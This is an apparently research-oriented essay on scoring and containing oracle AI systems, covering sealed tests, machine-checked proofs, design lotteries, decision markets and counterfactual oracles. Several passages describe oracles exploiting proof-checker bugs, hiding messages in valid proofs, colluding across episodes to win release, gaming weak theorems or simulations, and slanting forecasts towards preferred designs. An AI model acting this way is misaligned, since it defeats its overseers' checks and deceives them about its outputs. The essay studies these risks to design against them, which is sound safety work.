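Most of these difficulties disappear when the task is narrow and a computer can simulate all of it. Chess in a sealed machine is the same game that the program will later play with people, so the program has no difference to detect. After release, it can still only choose legal moves. A typical position has about 30 of them, so each choice conveys less than five bits, which leaves little room for manipulation.

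The same reasoning covers programs that estimate how long a mouse will live, compress a file, predict how a protein folds or sort old invoices. People have to run the test on a separate machine with no network, let nothing out except the score, and wipe the machine afterwards. They also have to keep the same limits after release. If a company connects its chess program to the internet to look up openings, the test no longer shows how the program will behave.

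The delivery scheduler is harder to test automatically. A firm can simulate its 30 vans using last year's orders and traffic, and a sealed machine can run thousands of simulated days in an afternoon. But if the simulated drivers never get tired or resign, the best-scoring scheduler may give every driver a five-minute lunch break. The firm can correct that once it notices, but the oracle will keep finding schedulers that exploit whatever the simulation still leaves out.

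No existing simulation comes close to covering what agents that negotiate, trade, do research or design other agents would do after release. A live test could affect real people, and an artificial one might be easy to recognise. A sealed test can fairly score the programs in Giammona's suite of games as game players. But people would apply any principles of general competence they learned from those programs outside the games, and the oracle's score doesn't measure how well the principles work there.

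## Asking for a design with a proof

A sealed test can score a chess program fairly, but the scorer has to run the program. James Giammona's other entry in *Contest* avoids this by asking the oracle to prove an important mathematical theorem in a form a computer can check step by step. After an erasure, a small program called a proof checker goes through the hidden proof. The oracle's loss is 0 if the checker accepts the proof and 1 if it doesn't.

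Written as a reward, a score of this kind is

R = I_E · [o ∈ V(T)]

Here T is the theorem, which people write before they ask, and V(T) is the set of all its valid proofs. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is in V(T) and 0 otherwise. The rules of logic determine V(T), so nothing the oracle writes can change it, and the independence condition holds. The episode can end within minutes, without anybody reading the answer. In read episodes, a machine can run the same check first and withhold any answer that fails, which is impossible with a forecast of next year's profit.

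Another entrant proposed a reward of 1 for a correct proof, minus infinity for a false one and 0 if the oracle runs out of time. The infinite penalty is too harsh. Even if the oracle is 99.9999% sure of its proof, its expected reward for submitting it is minus infinity, so it will let the time run out. With a penalty of 99, it would submit any proof it thought more than 99% likely to pass.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

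Giammona expected two problems: people might not understand the proofs, and the oracle might exploit bugs in the checker.

The first problem has already arisen, and it doesn't affect the scoring. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and implies that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as raw research data and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A machine could therefore check the proof within a day, well before mathematicians had absorbed the argument.

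Length is no obstacle either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, and that the proof is about 13 million lines long. Checkers are also good at catching small errors that similarity measures miss. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

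### Bugs in the checker

Xena also warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier.

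Giammona had suggested using several checkers, perhaps picking one at random. The Collatz case shows that two checkers may not be enough, and picking one at random is weaker than requiring all of them to accept the proof. Suppose the oracle can't prove a theorem but knows of a bug in one of five checkers. If the machine picks one checker at random, a fake proof scores 0.2 on average, while admitting failure scores 0. If all five must accept the proof, the fake also scores 0. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can have all of them recheck a proof.

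The proof file can also be dangerous. Lean lets a file define its own syntax and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, including code that writes to the disk. A scorer that opened the oracle's file in Lean would therefore run the answer while checking it. A safer scorer would accept only an exported proof, which is a plain data file with no code to execute.

Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on how well people will catch such tricks. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass the automatic checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max reasons that AI companies will train models on Lean, that such training regularly produces models that cheat, and that a model able to get past both the kernel and the company's monitors could probably fool many people. Thomas also expects plenty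 of cheating but is betting against Max, because experts have many ways to examine a suspicious Lean proof. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error.

Thomas has a good argument for ordinary mathematics, but in an erased episode no expert is allowed to examine anything. People would have to automate the probes and build them into the scorer beforehand. They could still examine the proofs they receive in read episodes, but by then training may already have rewarded the oracle for fake proofs.

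### A controller for a water tank

The same method can score some agent specifications. People state a property that the agent must have, and the oracle supplies a program and a proof that the program has that property. A machine checks the proof without running the program.

Suppose a town wants a controller for a water tank whose level must never exceed 10 metres. Water flows in at no more than 0.3 metres a minute, and a fully open valve lets out 0.5 metres a minute. Once a minute, the controller reads the level and sets the valve. The oracle's program opens the valve fully whenever the level is above 9.5 metres. The proof has two cases:

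- If the level is at or below 9.5 metres, it can rise by at most 0.3 metres before the next reading, to 9.8.
- If the level is between 9.5 and 10 metres, the open valve lowers it by at least 0.2 metres before the next reading, to 9.8 or less.

A tank that starts the minute at or below 10 metres therefore ends it at or below 10 metres, and the same argument applies to every later minute. The proof covers every day on which the assumptions hold, whereas a test of 10,000 simulated days couldn't guarantee safety on day 10,001. If the controller would behave well in tests but flood the town after release, its proof would fail.

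The proof covers only what the theorem states. A program that opens the valve and never closes it also keeps the level below 10 metres, so it earns the same reward, but it leaves the town without water. The town can add a minimum level of 2 metres, but then it must also think of worn valves, water pressure and the people downstream. The assumptions matter just as much. The proof assumes less rain, so it remains valid even if a storm brings in 0.6 metres a minute. But the level then rises by 0.1 metres a minute even with the valve fully open, and the tank eventually overflows.

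### Writing the theorem

For the tank, an engineer can write both the property and the assumptions in a few lines. A theorem that an assistant never deceives its user would need formal definitions of what the user believes, what is true, and which false beliefs the assistant has caused. Nobody has written definitions of these that work. An assistant selling a car could satisfy a simpler property, such as never contradicting a certain database, and still mislead the buyer by mentioning that the car passed its last inspection but not that it crashed the following week. One contestant wanted the oracle to give a proof checker a proof that it was really trying to maximise the score people gave it, which would require an equally difficult definition of trying.

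Scoring a design therefore now depends on writing the right theorem, and even a short theorem can be misstated. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstatement relied on Lean's convention that subtracting whole numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. It required only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be 0, not that the sum equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even target from 6 up, including 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

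An engineer could make the same mistake with the tank. If the level is a whole number of centimetres and the theorem requires 1,000 minus the level to be at least 0, every controller meets that requirement, including one that floods the town.

AI can help translate ordinary language into theorems, but somebody still has to judge whether the translation is right. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. That is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. Much of the paper's criticism concerns formal proofs that don't follow the written argument they supposedly verify. This mismatch matters little for an oracle, because any valid proof of the right theorem will do. But if the theorem is wrong, the reward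 is worthless, and a capable oracle will probably find the mistake before its users do.

### Messages in a valid answer

A valid proof of the right theorem can still contain hidden messages. One contestant assumed that a correct proof in a formal language had no room for them, but the reply was that anyone can add them quite easily as extra lemmas and steps. If each of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof allowed a choice between two equally good wordings, those choices could encode about 1.6 million characters, the length of several novels.

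The oracle could include a message without changing the score, just as it could choose the invoice agent that steals after release.

The contestant suggested training another oracle to detect hidden messages. Someone then asked how to get examples of such messages without running a dangerous oracle. Researchers could hide their own messages in proofs, but the detector would then learn to find only messages like theirs.

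A simpler precaution is to show people only the checker's verdict. The machine would delete the proof, and people would learn only that a theorem is provable, or that an AI with a certain property exists. This works when the verdict is all they need. But a town that wants a controller needs the program, even if it doesn't need the proof, and a controller can send signals by how it opens and closes the valve.

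### The shortest answer

A contestant called Gurkenglas proposed accepting only the shortest proof of the theorem. The oracle would also have to prove that no shorter one exists, and people would never see this second proof. The oracle would then lose its reward if it added extra lemmas. Another commenter suggested using alphabetical order to pick between equally short proofs, which would leave the oracle almost no choice of proof.

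This requirement is very demanding because the oracle would need an argument that rules out every text shorter than the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits there are about 10³⁰¹ of them. For agents, the rule also has the same drawback as any length penalty, since the shortest controller that keeps the tank below 10 metres may well be the one that leaves the valve open.

### A bound on the oracle's choice

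Gurkenglas then generalised the idea. Let L be the set of acceptable answers, such as all programs that satisfy the theorem, and let μ be a fixed probability distribution over texts that favours short ones. The simplest way to stop the oracle from choosing a harmful answer would be to draw one at random from L, with probabilities in proportion to μ. But people may have no practical way to make such a draw, so the oracle supplies a distribution p of its own and proves that it never departs too far from the random draw:

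p(x) ≤ c · μ(x) / μ(L) for every x in L

A machine checks the proof and draws the answer from p. If c is 1, p has to equal the random draw, and the oracle can only decide whether people get an answer, which is one bit of choice. If c is 2, the oracle can also restrict the draw to half of the acceptable answers, measured by their probability, which gives it a second bit. Each further doubling of c adds another bit. A low-bandwidth oracle is a special case in which L contains every message of n bits and c is 2ⁿ.

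The bound also limits the chance of drawing a harmful program. Suppose harmful programs make up one millionth of the acceptable ones, again measured by probability. The chance of drawing one is then at most c divided by a million, which is about 0.1% when c is 1,024. If c is a million or more, the bound gives no protection.

A small c therefore makes the answer safer but the oracle's task harder, because with c at 1 the oracle needs complete command of the set of acceptable answers. Gurkenglas said that starting low and raising c until the oracle answers would be disastrous if the oracle can cooperate with itself across episodes, since it could then refuse to answer until it had all the freedom it wanted.

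The more basic difficulty is that harmful programs may not be rare. Gurkenglas worried that a random draw from the programs that predict a sequence well might not be safe, even if careful human effort might find a safe one. If the theorem is too weak, most programs that satisfy it may be harmful, and limiting the oracle's choice among them doesn't help much.

### Formal guarantees for AI agents

Outside the contest, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues brought together several research programmes of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a model of the world it will act in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to check a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the tank example, the model consists of the limits on the flow of water, the specification is the 10-metre rule, and the verifier is the proof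 checker.

Writing programs together with proofs has since become much more realistic. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested ordinary language models on thousands of formal specifications. The models' success rates ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, a language with more automated proving. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of Lean's new kernels, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). If set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The kernel is also fast despite being verified, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

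People would ask the oracle for something very close to this, a useful program with a proof of a property they chose. But the property here concerns only con-leche itself, which doesn't act in the world. Even so, a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could let a false proof through. To reduce this risk, Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, so that a false proof would probably have to exploit bugs in two unrelated compilers. Hardware can fail too, and Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips.

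A common objection is that capable agents are too complicated for anybody to prove much about them. This objection is less serious when people can put a simple verified program around the agent. The tank proof doesn't depend on what happens at or below 9.5 metres, so a neural network that nobody understands could run the valve at those levels, and the verified rule could take over above them. The town would keep its guarantee against flooding whatever the network did.

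But this works only because the tank has a gauge that shows when the verified rule should take over. An assistant that talks to people has no gauge for deception. An agent that manages a pension fund can have a provable limit on the size of each payment, but the rule can't distinguish a good investment from a theft if both are within the limit.

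## Forecasting listed designs and building one at random

A pension fund can try an agent for a year and count the money afterwards, even though it can't write a theorem that separates a good investment from a theft. If its engineers have several designs and don't know which is best, an oracle can help them choose. The oracle only has to judge the listed designs, without writing a specification itself.

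### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answers from a short list. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and to allow only shorter messages. People always read the answers, with no erasure, so safety depends on how little the oracle can say. The oracle must also optimize only for the current answer, because a series of harmless answers can add up to a harmful message.

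Since people read the answer, the oracle may still be able to make it come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the oracle's reply doesn't change which answer is best. Asking which of ten bridges is strongest probably meets this test. Asking which of ten start-ups will raise the most money fails it if investors follow the oracle's advice.

An oracle's answer can do harm even if it contains only a few bits. In one of Dai's entries in *Contest*, the oracle picks an action from a list written by people, and judges later rate the consequences. A commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the options would stop it, the oracle will recommend a different option, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward. Another of Dai's entries, "Bug Finder", looks more useful for checking designs. The oracle names a place in some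 code and a type of bug, experts search there, and the reward depends on how serious a bug they find. For a specification of 4,000 lines and eight types of bug, there are 32,000 possible answers, so each answer carries about 15 bits.

In Armstrong's example for the contest, a funder wants to support one of a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth version compares the oracle's pick with a random rival over a year. The counterfactual oracle is instead asked which team would most consistently beat any rival. If its answer is erased, the funder picks two teams at random and compares them at the end of the year. The judges haven't seen the answer, so it can't sway them, but a random pair has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of including the oracle's pick.

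In another entry, the oracle gets feedback every time, without needing an erasure. The oracle ranks a million experiments by how much people would learn from them. A program picks three at random, people carry them out without knowing the ranking, and experts then rank the three. The oracle gets a positive score only if its order matches theirs, which a random order would do one time in six. Afterwards the program shows people the oracle's ten top-ranked experiments in random order. The entrant noted that people could run the three experiments before they switch the oracle on. The drawback is that a choice of ten experiments from a million can convey about 178 bits, compared with 20 bits for naming one.

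### A lottery among designs

The same approach works for agents. People write n specifications, and the oracle forecasts how well each would perform. If there is no erasure, people read the forecasts and build the most promising design. After an erasure, a machine draws one of the n designs at random. People build that design and use it for a year, and the machine compares its measured performance with the oracle's hidden forecast. With J for the number of the drawn design, V_J for its performance and o_J for the forecast, the reward is

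R = −I_E · (V_J − o_J)²

Independence holds if neither the draw nor the measurement depends on the oracle's answer. The random device gives each design a probability of 1/n without using the answer. Once it has drawn design i, the engineers work from a text that people wrote beforehand, and nobody who builds, uses or measures the agent has seen the forecasts. So for every design i and every possible measurement v,

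P(J = i, V_J = v | E, o) = (1/n) · P(Vᵢ = v | E, J = i)

and the right-hand side doesn't contain o. The expected reward is then

E(R | o) = −(P(E)/n) · Σ [Var(Vᵢ | E, J = i) + (E(Vᵢ | E, J = i) − oᵢ)²]

The variances are constants, so the oracle does best by reporting, for each design, the performance it expects if the lottery selects that design.

A different answer changes only the forecast, not the agent. Because people haven't seen the forecasts, they can do the measuring, and the score can include customer complaints or a panel's opinion. The agent can also do its real job instead of a simulated one. If a pension agent would steal as soon as it controlled real money, it would do so during the trial year, and an accurate forecast would have to include the loss. But an agent that waits two years to steal would still get a good forecast.

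A table of 1,024 two-digit forecasts holds about 6,800 bits, which is more than enough for a message. The machine could therefore show people only the number of the design with the highest forecast, which takes ten bits.

### A penalty of minus infinity

A contestant called sandfort proposed a score for an oracle that names a single design. After an erasure, people draw a design l at random. If the oracle's pick o matches l, the reward is R(l), the design's measured performance. Otherwise the reward is minus infinity.

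This has the same flaw as the infinite penalty for a false proof. With two or more designs, every pick has some chance of missing the draw, so its expected reward is

R(o)/n + (1 − 1/n) · (−∞) = −∞

The best design and the worst one tie, and the oracle has no reason to prefer either. A finite penalty k repairs the score:

R(o)/n − (1 − 1/n)k

Here R(o) is the performance the oracle expects from the design it picks. The penalty term is the same for every pick, so the oracle does best by picking the design with the highest expected performance. This holds for any finite k, including zero.

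The repaired score is correct but very weak. With 1,024 designs and no penalty, a pick with an expected performance of 0.9 scores 0.00088 per erasure on average, and a pick with 0.8 scores 0.00078. At an erasure rate of 1%, the draw matches the pick once in 102,400 questions. The firm could save money by building an agent only after a match, but then everyone involved would know the oracle had chosen the design, which might affect how they rate it. An oracle that forecasts every design gets a score at each erasure, or once in 100 questions. If the firm can afford to build several designs after an erasure, it can add up their scores, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for any set of questions that share an erasure.

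Another contestant applied the matching idea without a list. After an erasure, a machine generates a random text of n bits, and the oracle earns a point if it predicted that text and the text correctly answers the question. The oracle gains nothing by predicting a text that would get it released, because if the machine draws that text, people release the oracle whatever it predicted. The argument is sound, but for a text of 1,000 bits a match would take about 10³⁰¹ draws. The contestant also admitted that the oracle might predict a text that people wrongly accept as correct.

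sandfort conceded that the matching score makes a low-bandwidth oracle no safer. When the draw matches the pick, people do what they would have done if they had read the pick and followed it. If a listed design would take control of the measuring equipment and award itself a perfect result, it is the oracle's best pick. Forecasting doesn't solve this either, since an honest oracle would forecast a perfect measurement for that design and the firm would build it.

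### Why every option needs a chance

Economists and computer scientists had already studied a similar problem in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. A decision maker opens a betting market on the results of each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert corrects only A's figure, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so the correction earns nothing. But if the expert also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert expects to profit from correcting A's figure.

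Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no ordinary score can fix this if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the exact result for a single expert. No symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all actions and outcomes alike, guarantees that the expert's best report leads to the best action, describes that action honestly and leaves the expert with no incentive to lie about the other actions.

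In their example, applied here to designs, A works with a probability of 50% and B with a probability of 25%. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest expert gets A built and expects a score of −0.69. An expert who claims that A has only a 20% chance gets B built and expects a higher score, −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

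Chen and colleagues showed that a score can make honesty about every action the uniquely best policy if and only if each action always has some chance of being the one taken. Suppose that one design has no chance. Two experts who disagree only about that design then expect the same score from any given report, so their different honest reports can't both be uniquely best. If every design does have a chance, the decision maker can divide the ordinary score for design a by d_a, the probability of building it. The two factors cancel:

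Σ d_a · (1/d_a) · E(s_a) = Σ E(s_a)

The expert therefore expects the same total as if somebody built and scored every design.

Suppose the firm builds the design with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The expected scores are then:

| Rule | Honest report | A understated at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Always build the better forecast | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| 1% chance for the other design, ordinary score | −0.69 | −0.57 |
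| 1% chance for the other design, divided score | −1.26 | −1.48 |

The random choice hardly helps without the division. The erasure lottery does not need it, because every design has the same chance of being drawn and the oracle earns nothing for designs that people choose after reading its forecasts. The oracle's expected score is the same as under the method of Chen and colleagues, up to a constant factor.

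Their method gives a score for every decision, but some of the scores are enormous. When 1,024 designs share a 1% chance, the multiplier for an unlikely design is 102,400. They also proved that the decision maker's worst possible loss has no upper limit if the chance of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero. This matters most when the decision maker pays human experts with money. An oracle's reward is only a number, although rare and enormous rewards would probably make training erratic.

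*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends the method to securities markets. Traders don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that hold separate pieces of information and learn from such scores to solve a problem where the best choice varies with the situation.

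An oracle must also trust that the firm will build whatever design the lottery draws. If the firm would quietly draw again after getting an obviously terrible design, the oracle has no incentive to forecast such designs honestly. Chen and colleagues concede that the manager in their example has the same problem, because a promise to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible".

### Paying for a recommendation in shares

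Some decision makers won't choose actions at random and always follow the expert's recommendation. For this case, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, apart from forecasts of evidence the decision maker sees privately, a score with good incentives can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected utility is. Rewarding anything else, such as a forecast of the probability of a particular outcome, would tempt the expert to recommend predictable actions. For example, if the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, the quadratic rule gives an honest forecast of it a score of 0.1, but gives a score of 1 to an honest forecast of an action that is certain to end badly.

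Every score that meets their conditions amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In a simple version for positive utilities, the expert recommends a design, reports its expected performance as m and receives

m · V − m²/2

where V is the measured performance. It is as if the expert had bought m shares that each pay V, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. If the true expected performance is μ, the expert expects mμ − m²/2. This is highest when m = μ, and it then equals μ²/2, so better designs pay more. A design with an expected performance of 0.9 earns 0.405, and one with 0.6 earns 0.18. Claiming 1.0 for the better design would reduce the reward to 0.4.

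This method never requires anybody to build a bad design, and it works well for a human consultant. The repaired version of sandfort's score is a crude form of the same idea, since it gives the oracle a fixed 1/n share in the performance of the design it picks. But an oracle that holds a share gains from a high measurement however it comes about, and people read the oracle's recommendation before they reward it, so erasure no longer protects them. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the decision maker must put a number on every outcome, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants.

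### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules* gets around the 2010 result by using at least two forecasters. For the design that the firm builds, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The firm believes the most favourable forecast of each design and builds the design whose forecast is best. If the forecasters all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the firm builds the best design and they all describe it honestly. In the example with designs A and B, suppose one oracle dishonestly gives A a 20% chance and its rival says 50%. The firm builds A, so the dishonest oracle expects to lose 0.22 and its rival expects to gain 0.22. Steering the firm to B wouldn't help either oracle, because B's predictability raises both scores equally.

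Hubinger's zero-sum loss for nested questions did not affect training, because the distances it subtracted were fixed. Here, a forecast can change which design the firm builds, which also changes the rival's score. The paper tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions, and their forecasts for the other actions got worse. The decision maker's results stopped improving early without competition but kept improving with it.

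The paper also describes a less dangerous lottery. Under certain conditions on how the firm chooses, it can restrict the draw to designs it would be willing to build if it knew the truth, and honest forecasts of those designs are still the only equilibrium. The firm therefore never has to build a catastrophic design. However, the theorems assume that the forecasters share the same information. Two copies of one oracle could also tell the same lie and both score zero, as they would if both were honest. The theorems rule this out because either copy could gain by telling the truth alone, but copies that cooperate might not do so.

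### What the lottery costs

Without competing oracles, the firm builds some bad designs. At an erasure rate of 1%, it builds about 100 random agents for every 10,000 questions, and if 2% of the listed designs are harmful, about two of those agents will be harmful. The firm can weight the draw towards designs that look sensible. Independence still holds if it fixes the weights before it asks the question, but every design must keep some chance of being drawn. The firm can also remove dangerous designs from the list, although if it can identify all of them, it has less need of an oracle.

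A more basic limit is that the oracle can't propose a design. The firm could fill the list with 1,024 specifications drawn from an oracle that forecasts its engineers' work. If quality follows a bell curve, the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the firm could get a much better specification than its team usually writes. But the lottery would then sometimes build an agent from a specification an oracle wrote, which might contain a sign error.

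The highest of many forecasts also tends to be too high. Suppose the true performance of 1,024 designs averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the oracle's forecasts have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest forecast will be about 0.83, but the design behind it will perform at about 0.71, which still makes it a good choice. An oracle that maximised its score would correct for this by moving its forecasts closer to the average. Training may not teach it to make this correction for the design that people would actually build, because the lottery draws any particular design only once in 1,024 erasures.

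For the same reason, an oracle with a slight preference among the designs can determine the firm's choice with little expected loss of score. If the oracle expects a performance of 0.5 from a design and reports 1.0, it loses 0.25 when the lottery draws that design, or about 0.00024 per erasure on average. The oracle would lose more on average if the firm drew the design with the highest forecast more often, but the draw would then depend on the oracle's answer, and the firm would need to divide the scores as Chen and colleagues do.

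### A processor from many small answers

sandfort also had a way to get past the short list. To design a better computer processor, people ask a series of oracles for one small piece of advice each. They stop at the first erasure, build a processor from the advice they have so far, and use its performance in the score. If no erasure happens, they end up with a long set of instructions, which sandfort considered much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle.

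A hundred answers of ten bits each give 1,000 bits of advice. At an erasure rate of 1% per answer, only 37% of such series would reach the end, while at 0.1% about 90% would. The matching score is again wasteful because people would build about 1,000 processors for each match. If every oracle instead forecast the results of all 1,024 options for its step, there would be a score for every processor built.

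After an erasure at step 20, however, people have to finish the processor without the other 80 pieces of advice. The oracles therefore get the highest reward for advice that helps people who will soon be working alone. An unusual layout that performs very well only with the right choices at steps 60 and 85 would get a poor score at step 20, even if it would have been the best option with all 100 pieces of advice.

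The larger risk is that the oracles collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of people who trust only messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten. They ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. Each half is safe alone, but together they may form a message that gets both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, but this is impossible when nobody can judge one piece of advice until the processor is finished.

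Erasure removes part of the incentive. A message spread over all 100 answers is complete only if no erasure happens, and in that case every oracle receives zero reward. But people read the first 19 answers before they build and judge a processor at step 20. If the earlier oracles care about the twentieth oracle's reward, perhaps because they are copies of it, they can use their answers to influence the judges, much as in Dai's objection to nested questions.

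## Imagining the erasure instead of carrying it out

A lottery among designs sometimes forces a firm to spend a year with an agent drawn at random. Erasing an ordinary forecast leaves somebody without an answer. An oracle with a good enough model of the world might avoid both problems by calculating what would happen if nobody read its answer, which would let people read every answer.

Armstrong described an oracle of this kind in 2019, after Christiano asked whether a counterfactual oracle needs a reward function at all. Armstrong's oracle predicts the next item in a sequence. Its history contains past predictions and what happened after them, with a special message marking each turn in which an erasure hid the prediction. Before every new prediction, the oracle assumes that this message has just appeared. For the company in the earlier example, it would predict 6 with this assumption and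 10.5 without it. The difference shows how far a published forecast could move the profit.

That oracle learns what the message means from real erasures. But Armstrong added that an oracle with a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what, doesn't need the message. It can choose the prediction that would fit best if an erasure happened. In principle no erasure ever has to happen, as long as the model correctly describes what people do when they get no answer.

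### Planning for a blank screen

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moved the erasure entirely into the model. The system learns a model of the real world, deliberately changes it, works out which action does best in the changed model and then performs that action in the real world. An oracle can only display text on a screen. In the changed model the screen always stays blank, and the oracle picks the text that best predicts what happens there. Independence holds because no answer reaches anybody in the changed model, even though real people see every answer.

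The oracle has to predict what people do in front of a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of this. Holtman suggests using periods in which people asked about something else. If readers ask about one of 26 companies each month, in turn, every company goes 25 months out of 26 without a forecast of its own. That provides far more data than an erasure rate of 1% would, but the data are less clean. A forecast for one company may reveal something about its competitors. And if readers choose which company to ask about, they may ask mostly about companies in trouble, so the months without a forecast would be unusually quiet, a bias that random erasure avoids.

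Holtman notes that the imagined people may also react to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle. Hudson and Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the counterfactuals people know how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement. Random erasures can train an oracle to assume that its answer stays hidden, but other oracles can then bring back self-confirming prophecies. If the oracle instead assumes that it doesn't exist, people in the imagined world have a reason to build one like it. Only a world in which nobody can build oracles avoids the problem, and no real episode takes place in such a world. That world would also be very different from ours, so its researchers might still do useful safety work, but they wouldn't write good policies for delaying advanced AI.

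A model can represent that world without anyone having to create it, which is an advantage over erasure. But nobody can check the predictions, and Hudson and Treutlein warn that training might favour imagined worlds that are easy to predict over accurate ones. They suggest a compromise in which the oracle assumes that a simpler oracle with fixed answers has taken its place.

These imagined worlds don't help with an agent specification, because nobody in them builds the agent. The oracle would instead have to imagine that people receive a particular design and run it.

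One of Holtman's safety mechanisms shuts an agent down when its projected power passes a limit. If the agent builds a second agent, the second one probably won't contain the mechanism, because including it would lower the first agent's score. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such agents in an emergency is unsolved. An oracle that only displays text can't build anything, but an agent that people build from its text doesn't inherit the oracle's restrictions either.

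### Training on the past alone

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system that can consider what happens when people do use its answers. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide this system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which only gives probabilities. The design tolerates misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator because the estimator must approve its proposals.

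LawZero also changes the training data to mark statements as claims, because most text records what somebody said, which may be false. The sentence "this agent never makes unauthorised payments" becomes a claim that a certain vendor made on a certain date, and the estimator has to judge separately whether it is true. Otherwise, each advertisement for the agent would count as further evidence that it is safe.

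The central safety property is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the estimator's training depends on what its answers cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice among its saved versions never favour an estimator because of the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The estimator trains on a fixed set of past records. It can learn that forecasting a bank run makes depositors withdraw their money, but causing withdrawals never improves its score.

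The formal definition uses a relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An estimator Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every event y, context x and relabelling σ. It must therefore treat two futures alike if only a preference could tell them apart.

The paper illustrates this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the estimator has forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy wouldn't stop the estimator from steering the number towards 5. It could do this by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. But swapping left and right around 0 leaves this world unchanged, so an invariant estimator that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast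 25% at 3. The steering rule forecasts 75% at both, so the definition excludes it. Steering towards 0 is still possible, because the swap leaves that rule unchanged.

A half-trained estimator will make lopsided errors that break the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the objective and the training process. They admit that even this is hard to verify from outside.

### Publishing an answer as an intervention

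Fornasiere and colleagues would train the estimator only on questions of the form "if you were to output q, how likely would y be?" Bengio and colleagues treat the output as an intervention, written do(·), which sets a value from outside. If the estimator instead treated its forecast of a bank run as evidence, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble. An intervention rules out that inference because the forecast is set regardless of the bank's state and can affect only later events.

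Each such question has one correct answer, so the estimator has nothing to choose. The software around it, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

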